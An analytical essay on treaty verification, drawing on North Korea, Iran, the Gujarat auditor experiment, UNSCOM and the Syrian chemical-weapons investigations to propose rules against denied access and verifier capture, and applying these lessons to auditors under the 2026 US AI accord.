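North Korea controlled what inspectors could see but not what the IAEA concluded. Fifty-three days after North Korea cut the first seal, the IAEA's Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. No member voted against the finding, although the Board then included Cuba, China, Russia and Iran.

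North Korea claimed that the United States had captured the Agency. *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (KCNA, 2003) calls the Agency "a servant and a spokesman for the US". American satellite images had helped direct the Agency to the waste sites in 1992, but the 2003 finding did not depend on American evidence. The Board declared a breach because the Agency could not verify the country's nuclear material and North Korea would not cooperate. North Korea's own letters confirmed that it had ended the monitoring. The Board did not find that North Korea was enriching uranium. A finding of denied access is hard to invent because both sides know whether inspectors were let in.

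The expulsion destroyed continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where controlled material has been. In August 2007 the Agency reported that it had been unable to draw any conclusions about North Korea's nuclear activities since 31 December 2002 (*IAEA Report on North Korea, August 17, 2007*, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, 2007). North Korea carried out a nuclear test during the four and a half years before inspectors returned in July 2007 under a new agreement. The inspectors sealed the Yongbyon plants again, but North Korea had the seals taken off the reprocessing plant in September 2008 and ended all cooperation in April 2009.

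Since then the Agency has relied on satellite images and published information, which can still reveal new construction. *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that Rafael Grossi told the Board in November 2026 that builders had begun a further extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September and finished the outside by late October. But satellite images can't be used to count the centrifuges inside or measure the uranium they produce.

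The finding also had little immediate effect. The Security Council went no further in April 2003 than to express concern.

### Who broke the Agreed Framework first

North Korea's letter of 12 December linked the end of the freeze to the end of fuel oil deliveries. Ri Je Son, head of its atomic energy department, wrote in *Letter from the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) that the United States had systematically violated the Agreed Framework and then "completely broken" it. The Foreign Ministry had made a longer case in November, which appears in the Acronym Institute's *'Time to Decide Who Is to Blame for the Collapse'* (2002). It said that Washington had drastically delayed the new reactors, planned a pre-emptive nuclear attack and listed the country in an "axis of evil". It also said that the fuel oil was the only part of the bargain anyone had kept, and that Washington had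 cut it off in response to North Korea's offer of a non-aggression treaty.

The United States argued that North Korea's secret enrichment had broken the deal before these events. KEDO's board (the United States, South Korea, Japan and the European Union) called the programme a "clear and serious violation" of the Agreed Framework, the NPT and the safeguards agreement (KEDO 2002). President George W. Bush said in March 2003 that the United States had honoured its side of the deal, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*.

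North Korea had grounds to complain about delay. KEDO poured the first reactor's concrete only in August 2002, and its schedule put delivery of the first key nuclear parts in mid-2005, two years after the reactors' target date. But the delay was public, and North Korea could protest or stop cooperating in stages. Secret enrichment defeated the purpose of the deal. If North Korea was enriching uranium while the oil was still arriving, as Washington said, the oil cut-off can't explain it.

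The expulsion was a breach whichever side was right about the freeze. North Korea told the Agency that the freeze came from a bargain with Washington, not an agreement with the IAEA, so the inspectors' mission had "automatically" ended when the freeze did. This was partly true, since the Agreed Framework had created the job of monitoring the freeze. But the 1992 safeguards agreement separately required the Agency to check nuclear material at the same plants. ElBaradei accepted that North Korea was restarting the plants and offered to switch from monitoring the freeze to monitoring under the safeguards agreement, which would have left the seals on the fuel rods.

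KEDO's decision also had drawbacks. It cut off the oil based on the American account, while the IAEA was still waiting for an answer. Continuing the deliveries would have rewarded a government that had apparently cheated, but the oil was also the main thing North Korea stood to lose by sending the inspectors away. When a country allows inspections in return for a benefit, withdrawing the benefit as a punishment may end the inspections as well.

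### Iran's gradual version

Iran also reduced monitoring that it had accepted in a political deal, and found that it could trade monitoring for milder treatment and withdraw it in retaliation. In 2015 it agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its nuclear programme and allow extra inspections and cameras in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018. From February 2021 Iran let some of the cameras keep recording but withheld the recordings from the Agency. That September, Western governments dropped a planned resolution against Iran after it agreed to prolong some of the monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. When the Board did pass a critical resolution in June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras.

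The inspectors Iran rejected in September 2023 were experts on uranium enrichment. Grossi said they made up about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. Iranian officials linked the rejections to American and European pressure at the Board. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state can object to an inspector when the Agency proposes one or at any later time, and the Agency must then propose somebody else. The Director General can take the matter to the Board if repeated refusals impede inspections. The agreement doesn't say how many refusals are too many, so a state can remove inspectors who know its plants well without clearly breaking it.

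After the attacks of June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law passed by its parliament. It cited safety and the Agency's failure to condemn the attacks, as Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, later said the law required a decision on each inspection request after coordination with the Supreme National Security Council, according to *Grossi*, a report by the Iranian news agency ABNA. Inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities by November 2025, Grossi said in a statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). The war that began in February 2026 set back their return.

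By November 2026, inspectors had not visited the bombed sites for more than sixteen months, and their only recent visit had been to Bushehr in September, Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported. In the same month's report to the Board, the Agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and asked Iran for "incremental steps" toward normal inspections. Two days after news of that request appeared, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected the inspections were meant to show how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

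That suspicion has some basis, since an account of which halls survived would help anyone planning another attack. The Agency could meet part of the objection by reporting how much uranium it found but not the condition of the buildings. Iran could also declare its remaining stock on paper without opening any site, as the Board asked it to do in June 2026. Its failure to do this is harder to excuse than its refusal to let inspectors into damaged buildings.

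On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the attacks began that day and prevented the visit. The Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Its latest figure for Iran's highly enriched uranium is an estimated 440.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025. The Agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of this remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but the Agency can't check.

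### Rules that make denial costly

Denying access should count as a breach in itself. The IAEA comes close to this, because its Board can report a state whose material the Agency cannot verify, as it did with North Korea in 1993 and 2003. But the Board has to vote each time, and in Iran's case it waited fifteen months. A new treaty could let the head of the verification body certify the date access stopped, and treat the breach as established after, say, 30 days unless the members voted otherwise. A false finding is unlikely because the facts are few and easy to check.

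How strongly a denial of access suggests a hidden breach depends on the circumstances. Suppose again that 20% of inspected states are in breach, and that 30% of violators but only 2% of innocent states would expel inspectors in peacetime. Of 1,000 states, 60 violators and 16 innocent states would expel them, so an expulsion would raise the chance of a hidden breach to 79%, about as much as an honest breach report would. If someone had bombed the sites, and 60% of violators and 40% of innocent states would then keep inspectors out, a denial would raise the chance to only 27%. These figures are invented, but the difference between them is a good reason to punish denial because it prevents others from checking for a breach, not as proof of cheating.

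A fair rule therefore needs an exception for real danger, but the exception should cover only the damaged buildings and end once safety experts from outside the dispute say that people can go in. The state would still have to submit its accounting reports during that time. Without these limits, a state could use one ruined building as a reason to keep inspectors out of its whole programme.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection must let inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The 2015 Iran deal allowed up to 24 days to settle disputes over access to undeclared sites. Five of the eight members of its joint commission could decide the matter, so Iran, Russia and China could not together block access. A suitable limit depends on how quickly evidence disappears. At Turquzabad, inspectors found uranium particles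 months after scraping of the site began, so 24 days may be tolerable for uranium. Computer records would need a much shorter limit.

A deadline can't force a state to admit inspectors, so it mostly serves to set a clear date for the breach. In 1993 North Korea missed the Board's deadline and the finding of breach followed within days, but the inspectors never saw the waste. The Agreed Framework then replaced the deadline with a condition based on the progress of a construction project, which the inspectors did not control.

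Cameras that send pictures to the verifier's headquarters can show when someone covers them, even if no inspector is in the country. At Yongbyon they would have added little warning, because two inspectors were there and reported the damage at once. They would have mattered more in Iran after February 2021, when the recordings stayed in Iranian hands, because an inspected party that holds the data can decide later whether to hand it over. But live pictures of a sensitive plant are useful to spies, so a state may agree to send only a signal that the camera is working and a seal is intact, with the pictures held in a neutral country.

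A treaty should limit how many inspectors a state can reject. Suppose a verifier has 100 inspectors, ten of whom would go easy on a particular state. With no limit, the state can reject the other 90. If it can reject at most ten, at least 80 of the remaining 90 will be strict. A single overall cap would not have solved Iran's case, because losing a few enrichment specialists hurts more than losing many generalists. The cap should apply separately to each specialism, and a rejected inspector should keep working until a replacement with similar experience arrives. States do need some right of refusal, since an inspector could be a spy. A state that suspects this could ask for the inspector's immediate suspension and show its evidence to a small panel.

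Baseline data that inspectors collected before losing access remains useful. They recorded Iran's stock as 440.9 kilograms in June 2025, so Iran will one day have to account for all of it. The Isfahan plant has no such baseline because inspectors never visited it. This is a reason to inspect new facilities before they start work and to keep copies of all samples, drawings and inventories outside the inspected party's territory. A baseline quickly goes out of date if production continues, and it works only if the measured objects stay identifiable, which was no longer true of North Korea's reactor core after its hasty unloading in 1994.

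Some evidence can be gathered without a state's consent. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information that the Agency compares: what states declare, what inspectors collect, and other material such as news, scientific papers and information from other governments. Expelling inspectors ends the second stream and usually most of the first, leaving mainly the third. The IAEA runs a database that gathers published material twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. Krawec proposes a similar public database for AI because no government or company could veto it. It would cover announcements, patents and chip shipments, but it would be incomplete, and anyone hiding a project would try to keep it out of all three.

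The treaty should also keep the inspectors' mandate separate from any political bargain. North Korea and Iran could both argue that monitoring had ended because the other side had broken a deal. As Carlson notes of North Korea, the IAEA's mandate can be as wide or as limited as the parties make it. If governments add monitoring to a deal, they can also write that monitoring into the agreement with the verifier and give it its own end date, so that a quarrel about oil or sanctions doesn't end the monitoring.

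### A state that is ready to leave

None of these rules can keep inspectors in a country whose government has decided to give up the treaty. Counting expulsion as a breach gives the other members grounds to act, but North Korea had already faced a finding of breach in 1993 and could expect another. Its safeguards agreement lasted only as long as it was a party to the NPT, so it claimed that leaving the NPT freed it from both. The Agency considered the agreement still binding, but that did not get inspectors back into the country.

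A treaty can provide that inspection duties continue after a state withdraws, at least for equipment and material the state acquired as a member. This would remove North Korea's legal argument that withdrawal ended its duties, but a state could still keep inspectors out by force. Longer-lasting duties would also give cautious states more reason not to join.

How soon a state can build a new weapon after inspectors leave depends on the nuclear material and facilities it still has. In December 2002, more than 8,000 fuel rods were in a pond at Yongbyon, beside a reprocessing plant that North Korea had frozen but not dismantled. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that North Korea could turn the rods' plutonium into weapons-grade material within weeks. Senator Joe Biden thought this would be enough for four or five more weapons. The Agreed Framework had called for a way to dispose of the rods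 without reprocessing them in North Korea, but they were still there eight years later.

Shipping the rods abroad early would have protected the other parties better than cameras could. North Korea might well have refused, because, as Fischer pointed out, the remaining plant gave it leverage. Even so, if a state lets inspectors watch dangerous material but won't let anyone remove it, the other parties should plan for it to expel the inspectors.

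## Paying the verifier and controlling its evidence

An interested party can also influence inspectors who keep their jobs and have access to every site. Inspectors need salaries, equipment, laboratories and information about where to look, and whoever supplies these can put pressure on them or limit what they learn. Because the body's membership doesn't change, an outsider who looks only for suspicious appointments and dismissals will miss this kind of capture.

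### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects verifiers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its High Court has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. As safeguards, the court required auditors to hold a certificate, which the regulator can withdraw for false reports, and barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

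*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2013) found that these safeguards had failed. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants in the study that used the ordinary system paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator's staff distrusted the reports and barely read them.

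The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
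3. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. These colleges never audited plants of this type themselves.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

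Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The re-checks found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit.

The pattern was similar, though less extreme, across all the pollutants. The last row of the table is calculated from the researchers' estimates, assuming the re-checks were accurate.

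| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Minimum share of auditors' "within the limit" readings that were false | 34% | 8% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. The same firms filed false reports when plants chose and paid them, so the improvement came mostly from the change in incentives.

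About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. The drop was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the drop. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

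Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports made plants cleaner only where a serious penalty was likely to follow.

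Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, because an auditor whom nobody checked could keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant.

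### What carries over to treaties

The experiment shows that certificates and rotation give weak protection if the inspected party chooses and pays the inspector. Most treaty bodies avoid the most direct form of this problem, since a state does not hire its own IAEA inspectors. But Iran's rejection of experienced inspectors in 2023 gave it some influence over who inspected it, and a state that pays a large share of the budget has influence over the whole organization, as the United States had at the OPCW in 2002.

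Paying for accuracy could also work in a treaty body. Gujarat's auditors earned more when their findings matched the re-check, whatever it showed, so the scheme gave them no reason to invent pollution, as a bonus for each breach found would have.

Gujarat also differs from a treaty system in that its regulator could close a plant, whereas nobody has that kind of authority over a government. In each year and under both systems, roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were among them. Better auditors do not help when a party stays out of the system altogether, as North Korea has done since 2009.

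The researchers also had hundreds of readings, enough to see that too many were just below the limit. A treaty body may have only one report on one suspected site, so it can't look for such a pattern. The colleges could also measure the same pollutant at the same outlet days later, whereas a government can clean a building or delete a computer record before anyone returns.

The experiment provides little evidence about capture by a rival, because no enemy of the plants was paying auditors to accuse them. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the re-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

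### The UN inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows how a verifier can come to depend on a rival of the inspected party. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to oversee the elimination of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed experts and technology from governments, and more than 40 countries were assisting it by early 1999, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). The inspectors had good reason to want intelligence because Iraq was hiding evidence.

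UNSCOM inspectors took part in one eavesdropping operation. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial radio equipment that picked up the coded messages of Saddam Hussein's closest security forces. UNSCOM had the recordings delivered by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for interpretation.

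The United States later installed interception equipment in Iraq at UNSCOM's request. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, US officials gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the intercepted information relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Press reports said the information had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq in December 1998.

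Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that American officials defended what they had learned about the regime as a byproduct of the inspections. UN resolutions explicitly called on governments to give UNSCOM intelligence, and the Iraqi units that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein.

That defence doesn't cover a second operation, which Gellman (1999) described in the Washington Post on 2 March. In March 1996 UNSCOM began sending pictures from its remote cameras to Baghdad by radio, so that inspectors no longer had to drive out and collect tapes. The American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons.

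Gellman's sources said that the United States concealed this from Butler and his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, although the CIA informed Duelfer. American officials had accepted the risk of discrediting international arms control because they thought discovery was unlikely. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed the transmissions, and British intelligence intercepted the agent's message and asked the Americans about it in May 1997.

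Gellman relied on anonymous officials and on documents. Ekeus did not believe the story and said the Iraqis constantly took the relay stations apart and would have found anything odd. Spokesmen for the White House, CIA, Pentagon and State Department would not repeat the government's flat denials from January.

The disclosures began on 6 January 1999, when the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported on the first operation, citing sources in the office of Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999) rejected what unnamed "so-called confidants" had said about Annan's beliefs. Butler denied that his team had spied or helped others to spy. On 4 February he announced that he would not seek another term, though Security Council members had been criticising him before the stories appeared.

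The disclosures came after Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring that October, so they did not cause the bans. But they confirmed part of what Iraq had been saying for years, which made it harder to argue that UNSCOM should return. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that in March 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible and that monitoring serve only the Security Council's purposes. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC.

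Neither operation shows that the United States controlled UNSCOM's conclusions, so neither amounts to capture. The same UN panel broadly supported UNSCOM's work and found that important questions about Iraq's weapons remained open, although 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA.

But the first operation gave the United States a way to influence those conclusions. American officials decided which intercepts were relevant, and UNSCOM couldn't check what they had left out. They could have made Iraq look guiltier without forging anything, by passing on every suspicious conversation and omitting the innocent explanations. Sending the early recordings to three countries was little protection against this, because all three were hostile to Iraq.

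The affair also damaged trust in findings that did not come from eavesdropping. Outsiders who learned in 1999 that American agents had worked inside UNSCOM had reason to suspect more strongly that the United States also controlled its reports, and so to trust its accusations less. Annan, Butler and Ekeus all worried that the affair would make future arms control agreements harder to verify.

### The auditors in the US AI accord

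American AI companies are about to hire their own auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Later White House statements list SpaceX instead of xAI.) The accord is a voluntary domestic agreement, not a treaty. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it is not legally binding, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of supervising it.

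Each company promised to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors receive the reports. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. It set 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum internal standards, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then.

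The auditors will therefore start before the standards for the controls they must check are due. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

The accord's terms can be compared with both of Gujarat's systems.

| Question | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | US AI accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
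| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Random draw | The company |
| Who pays? | The plant | Central fund | Not stated, presumably the company |
| Who decides what to check? | The regulator, through a standard format | The same | Not stated |
| Who receives the report? | The plant and the regulator | The same | A committee of the company's board |
| Who re-checks the work? | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody named |
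| Who can drop the auditor? | The plant, by hiring another | The regulator, but not the plant | Not stated, presumably the company |

On paper, the accord's auditors have less protection than those in Gujarat's failed system, who were at least certified, used a standard format and sent their reports to a regulator. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies' contracts might fill some of these gaps, for example by guaranteeing auditors access to unreleased models or barring their dismissal over an unwelcome finding. As of early December, the published commitments did not settle whether the auditors could warn the government or whether the public would see any of their reports.

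The auditors' task is also unclear. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but under the December statement, as reported by CNA (2026), they are to "monitor model safety". An auditor with the first task could honestly approve weak controls that work as the company designed them, while the second task would require judging the model.

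Audit firms have complained about the gaps too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her examples are a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and one that helped design the controls it is reviewing. Her company sells AI audits and could gain from rules that keep out less qualified competitors, but the Gujarat case supports her concern. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) likewise warns that careless auditors can undercut careful ones, as seems to have happened with Gujarat's 10,000-rupee reports.

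There are reasons to expect better from the AI companies. Six famous companies have more to lose from a scandal than an obscure textile plant, and a large audit firm has a reputation to protect. The accord also sets no penalties that a clean report could help a company avoid. But while Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in concentrated markets, they say recent American experience shows it is not enough without regulatory oversight. A clean report could still help a company win customers or argue against regulation. The signatories also say it may make sense to turn these steps into law, and weak terms would matter more if that happened.

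Governments could instead license private verifiers that compete for AI developers' business. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this idea, predicts in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* that competition will improve the quality of the tests. But Gujarat's auditors were also certified and competed for business, which led to cheap, false reports. Competition rewards verifiers for giving customers what they want, so a licensing scheme would need someone other than the developer to assign the verifier.

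The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a separate proposal for mandatory testing, suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading AI companies. Such assessments would remove the companies' control over fees, but the main risk of interference would then come from the government, particularly if it wanted to favour one company or use the models itself.

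### Safeguards for money and evidence

A treaty should fund its verifier through assessed contributions, which each member owes under a fixed formula, rather than voluntary gifts, because a donor can attach conditions to a gift or stop giving after an unwelcome finding. Members can still fail to pay assessed contributions, as the OPCW found, so the treaty needs a penalty for arrears. IAEA members lose their vote once they owe as much as the previous two years' contributions, but a government could do a lot of damage before then.

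If a member that pays 22% of the budget, as the United States did at the OPCW, stopped paying, a reserve equal to half a year's budget would cover the gap for a little over two years. Capping each member's share would make the threat to withhold money smaller, but the other members would have to pay more, and poorer ones might object.

Inspectors should be assigned to states at random, and the limits on rejecting inspectors should apply after the draw. For AI companies, an outside body could draw auditors from a list of qualified firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Neither the auditor nor the company should be able to end the contract early without the outside body's consent. Few firms may have the necessary skills, and some of those will already sell other services to the companies. Barring firms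 from auditing companies that buy their other services would shrink the list further, so the outside body might have to train its own auditors.

Re-inspecting a sample catches inspectors who falsify reports often much better than those who do so rarely. If a second team re-checks a random 20% of reports and always spots a false one, an inspector who files ten false reports has an 11% chance of escaping notice, while one who files a single false report has an 80% chance. A careful captor who needs only one false report would accept that risk. A treaty body should therefore re-check nearly all reports on the most important sites and a random sample of the rest. The second team should have a different employer and no prospect of taking over the first team's work.

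Intelligence from governments can help a verifier decide where to look, but a finding of breach should rest on evidence that the verifier collected itself or can reproduce. UNSCOM needed outside intelligence because Iraq was concealing its weapons, so a ban on it would mainly benefit states that cheat. A better rule would require the verifier to record who supplied each item, ask for the original recording as well as the supplier's summary, and seek confirmation from a government with different interests.

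Using permanent staff instead of borrowed experts, as the UN panel recommended, reduces the risk that inspectors report to their own governments but doesn't remove it, since an intelligence service can recruit a UN employee too. It may also leave the body with less expertise, because many of the people who know how to build a weapon work for governments that have built one.

Custody records should show who held each sample, seal, camera and data file, and when. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two laboratories to analyse samples that leave the site, which makes it harder for one laboratory to hide or invent a result. The American team in Iraq returned repeatedly for "maintenance", so the verifier's own engineers should examine borrowed equipment before installation and after every repair. Ekeus was confident that Iraqi technicians would have found any hidden antennas, but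 if Gellman's account is right, inspection by the host country alone was not enough.

If a verifier publishes its methods, outsiders can check whether it reaches the same conclusion from the same evidence for a friend and for an enemy. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the White House to publish the confidential framework under which the US government reviews leading AI models, arguing that the process should be transparent.

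Some secrecy is necessary. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls just for the day. Similarly, an AI company that knew the test questions could train its model to answer them. A verifier can publish its rules for turning results into findings beforehand, and release the test questions and the dates of surprise visits afterwards.

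## Turning a finding into consequences

Even if an honest, well-funded verifier with full access reports a breach, there may be no consequences. A group of governments usually has to act on the report, and the same governments may have to renew the verifier's mandate, sometimes every year. If they can't agree, the default outcome takes effect.

### Who wins when governments disagree

| Rule | Example | Smallest group that can hold on to the default |
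| --- | --- | --- |
| No action unless a majority agrees | The IAEA Board reporting a state to the Security Council | 18 of 35 members, if all vote |
| No action if one state objects | The Security Council imposing sanctions | One permanent member |
| Action unless a large majority objects | A challenge inspection for chemical weapons | 11 of 41 Executive Council members |
| Action unless everyone objects | The WTO adopting a panel's ruling | One member |

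An accused state needs only enough friends to prevent agreement when nothing happens without a vote, but it has to find the votes to stop consequences that take effect by default. The Security Council needs nine of its 15 votes to act, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto any decision that isn't procedural.

The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but the Council adopted no resolution on the country for more than three years. It imposed its first sanctions 44 months after the report, in Resolution 1718 of 14 October 2006, in response to North Korea's first nuclear test five days earlier.

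The delay could be defended because sanctions might have ended disarmament talks sooner. China had been hosting those talks since August 2003, and North Korea promised there in September 2005 to give up its nuclear weapons. But no government had to defend the delay in a vote. A treaty could require a recorded vote within, say, 60 days of a referral. This would show who was blocking action, though it wouldn't make a permanent member vote yes.

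### Syria: letting the investigators' mandate expire

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria could report whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a separate body with the OPCW, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify the attackers. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) reports that the mechanism held Syrian government forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for two others. France cited the findings against both sides as proof of balance, but they are weaker evidence than that because no government on the Council wanted to protect Islamic State.

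The Mechanism's mandate was due to end at midnight on 17 November 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed all three drafts that won enough votes to extend it.

| Date (2017) | Draft | For | Against | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 October | One-year renewal | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | One-year renewal, with some changes to meet Russian concerns | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | Russia's own text, with new working methods | 4 | 7 | 4 |
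| 17 November | Japan's 30-day extension | 12 | 2 | 1 |

In October, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, wanted to wait for the report on Khan Shaykhun, due two days later, and discuss it before renewing the mandate. In November, Russia objected to the Mechanism's methods. In its draft resolution, summarised in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*, Russia regretted that investigators had not visited the attack sites and lacked a full chain of custody for their evidence.

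Those complaints had some merit. China and Egypt also wanted site visits, and Ethiopia, which voted for renewal, had doubts about the Khan Shaykhun report. The Mechanism had explained that security and the passage of time had prevented visits. But under Russia's preferred order (report, discussion, extension), investigators would have written their conclusions while a permanent member waited to decide whether they kept their jobs. That member could in effect have dismissed them without charges or a hearing. Even a late renewal does damage. Uruguay's delegate recalled that the Mechanism lost six months and many of its experienced staff because of one in 2016.

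Japan's draft would have kept the investigators at work for a month while governments negotiated, giving Russia time to seek better methods if that was its main aim. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* records that Russia vetoed that draft too. Britain's ambassador had already concluded that Russia would accept no investigation that blamed its ally.

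### Moving the job to a body without a veto

Governments that wanted the attackers named then turned to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. At a special session in June 2018, the Conference told OPCW staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) gives the vote as 82 to 24, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports 26 abstentions. The proposal needed two thirds of the yes and no votes, or 71 of 106. Had abstentions counted, it would have needed 88 and fallen six short. The same counting rule had allowed members to remove José Bustani as the OPCW's Director-General in 2002.

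The Russian Foreign Ministry accused the sponsors of bribery and blackmail, and complained that the decision gave the staff an "extrinsic authority". It gave no evidence of bribery, but the complaint about authority deserves an answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't mention naming culprits, and the Conference relied on its general power to oversee the treaty. India and South Africa also voted against the decision. If two thirds of those voting can add a power to use against Syria, they could add another to use against any state with few allies. The alternative in 2018, however, was that nobody would investigate who was responsible.

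The new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. No single state can let its mandate expire, although opponents can still contest its budget. The team establishes facts to a standard of "reasonable grounds", but only the OPCW's member governments can make a final finding of non-compliance. In its fifth report, OPCW (2026), the team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 named people. The report came more than nine years after the attack, when Bashar al-Assad, whose forces flew the helicopter, had already fled the country.

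The team's findings did have one consequence while Assad was in power. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty that Russia could not veto. It was weaker than Security Council sanctions, and there is no sign that it made Assad give up his remaining weapons. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that in 2026, with a new government's help, inspectors found undeclared chemical weapons, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta. The discovery confirmed the Conference's 2018 statement that Syria had failed to declare its whole arsenal.

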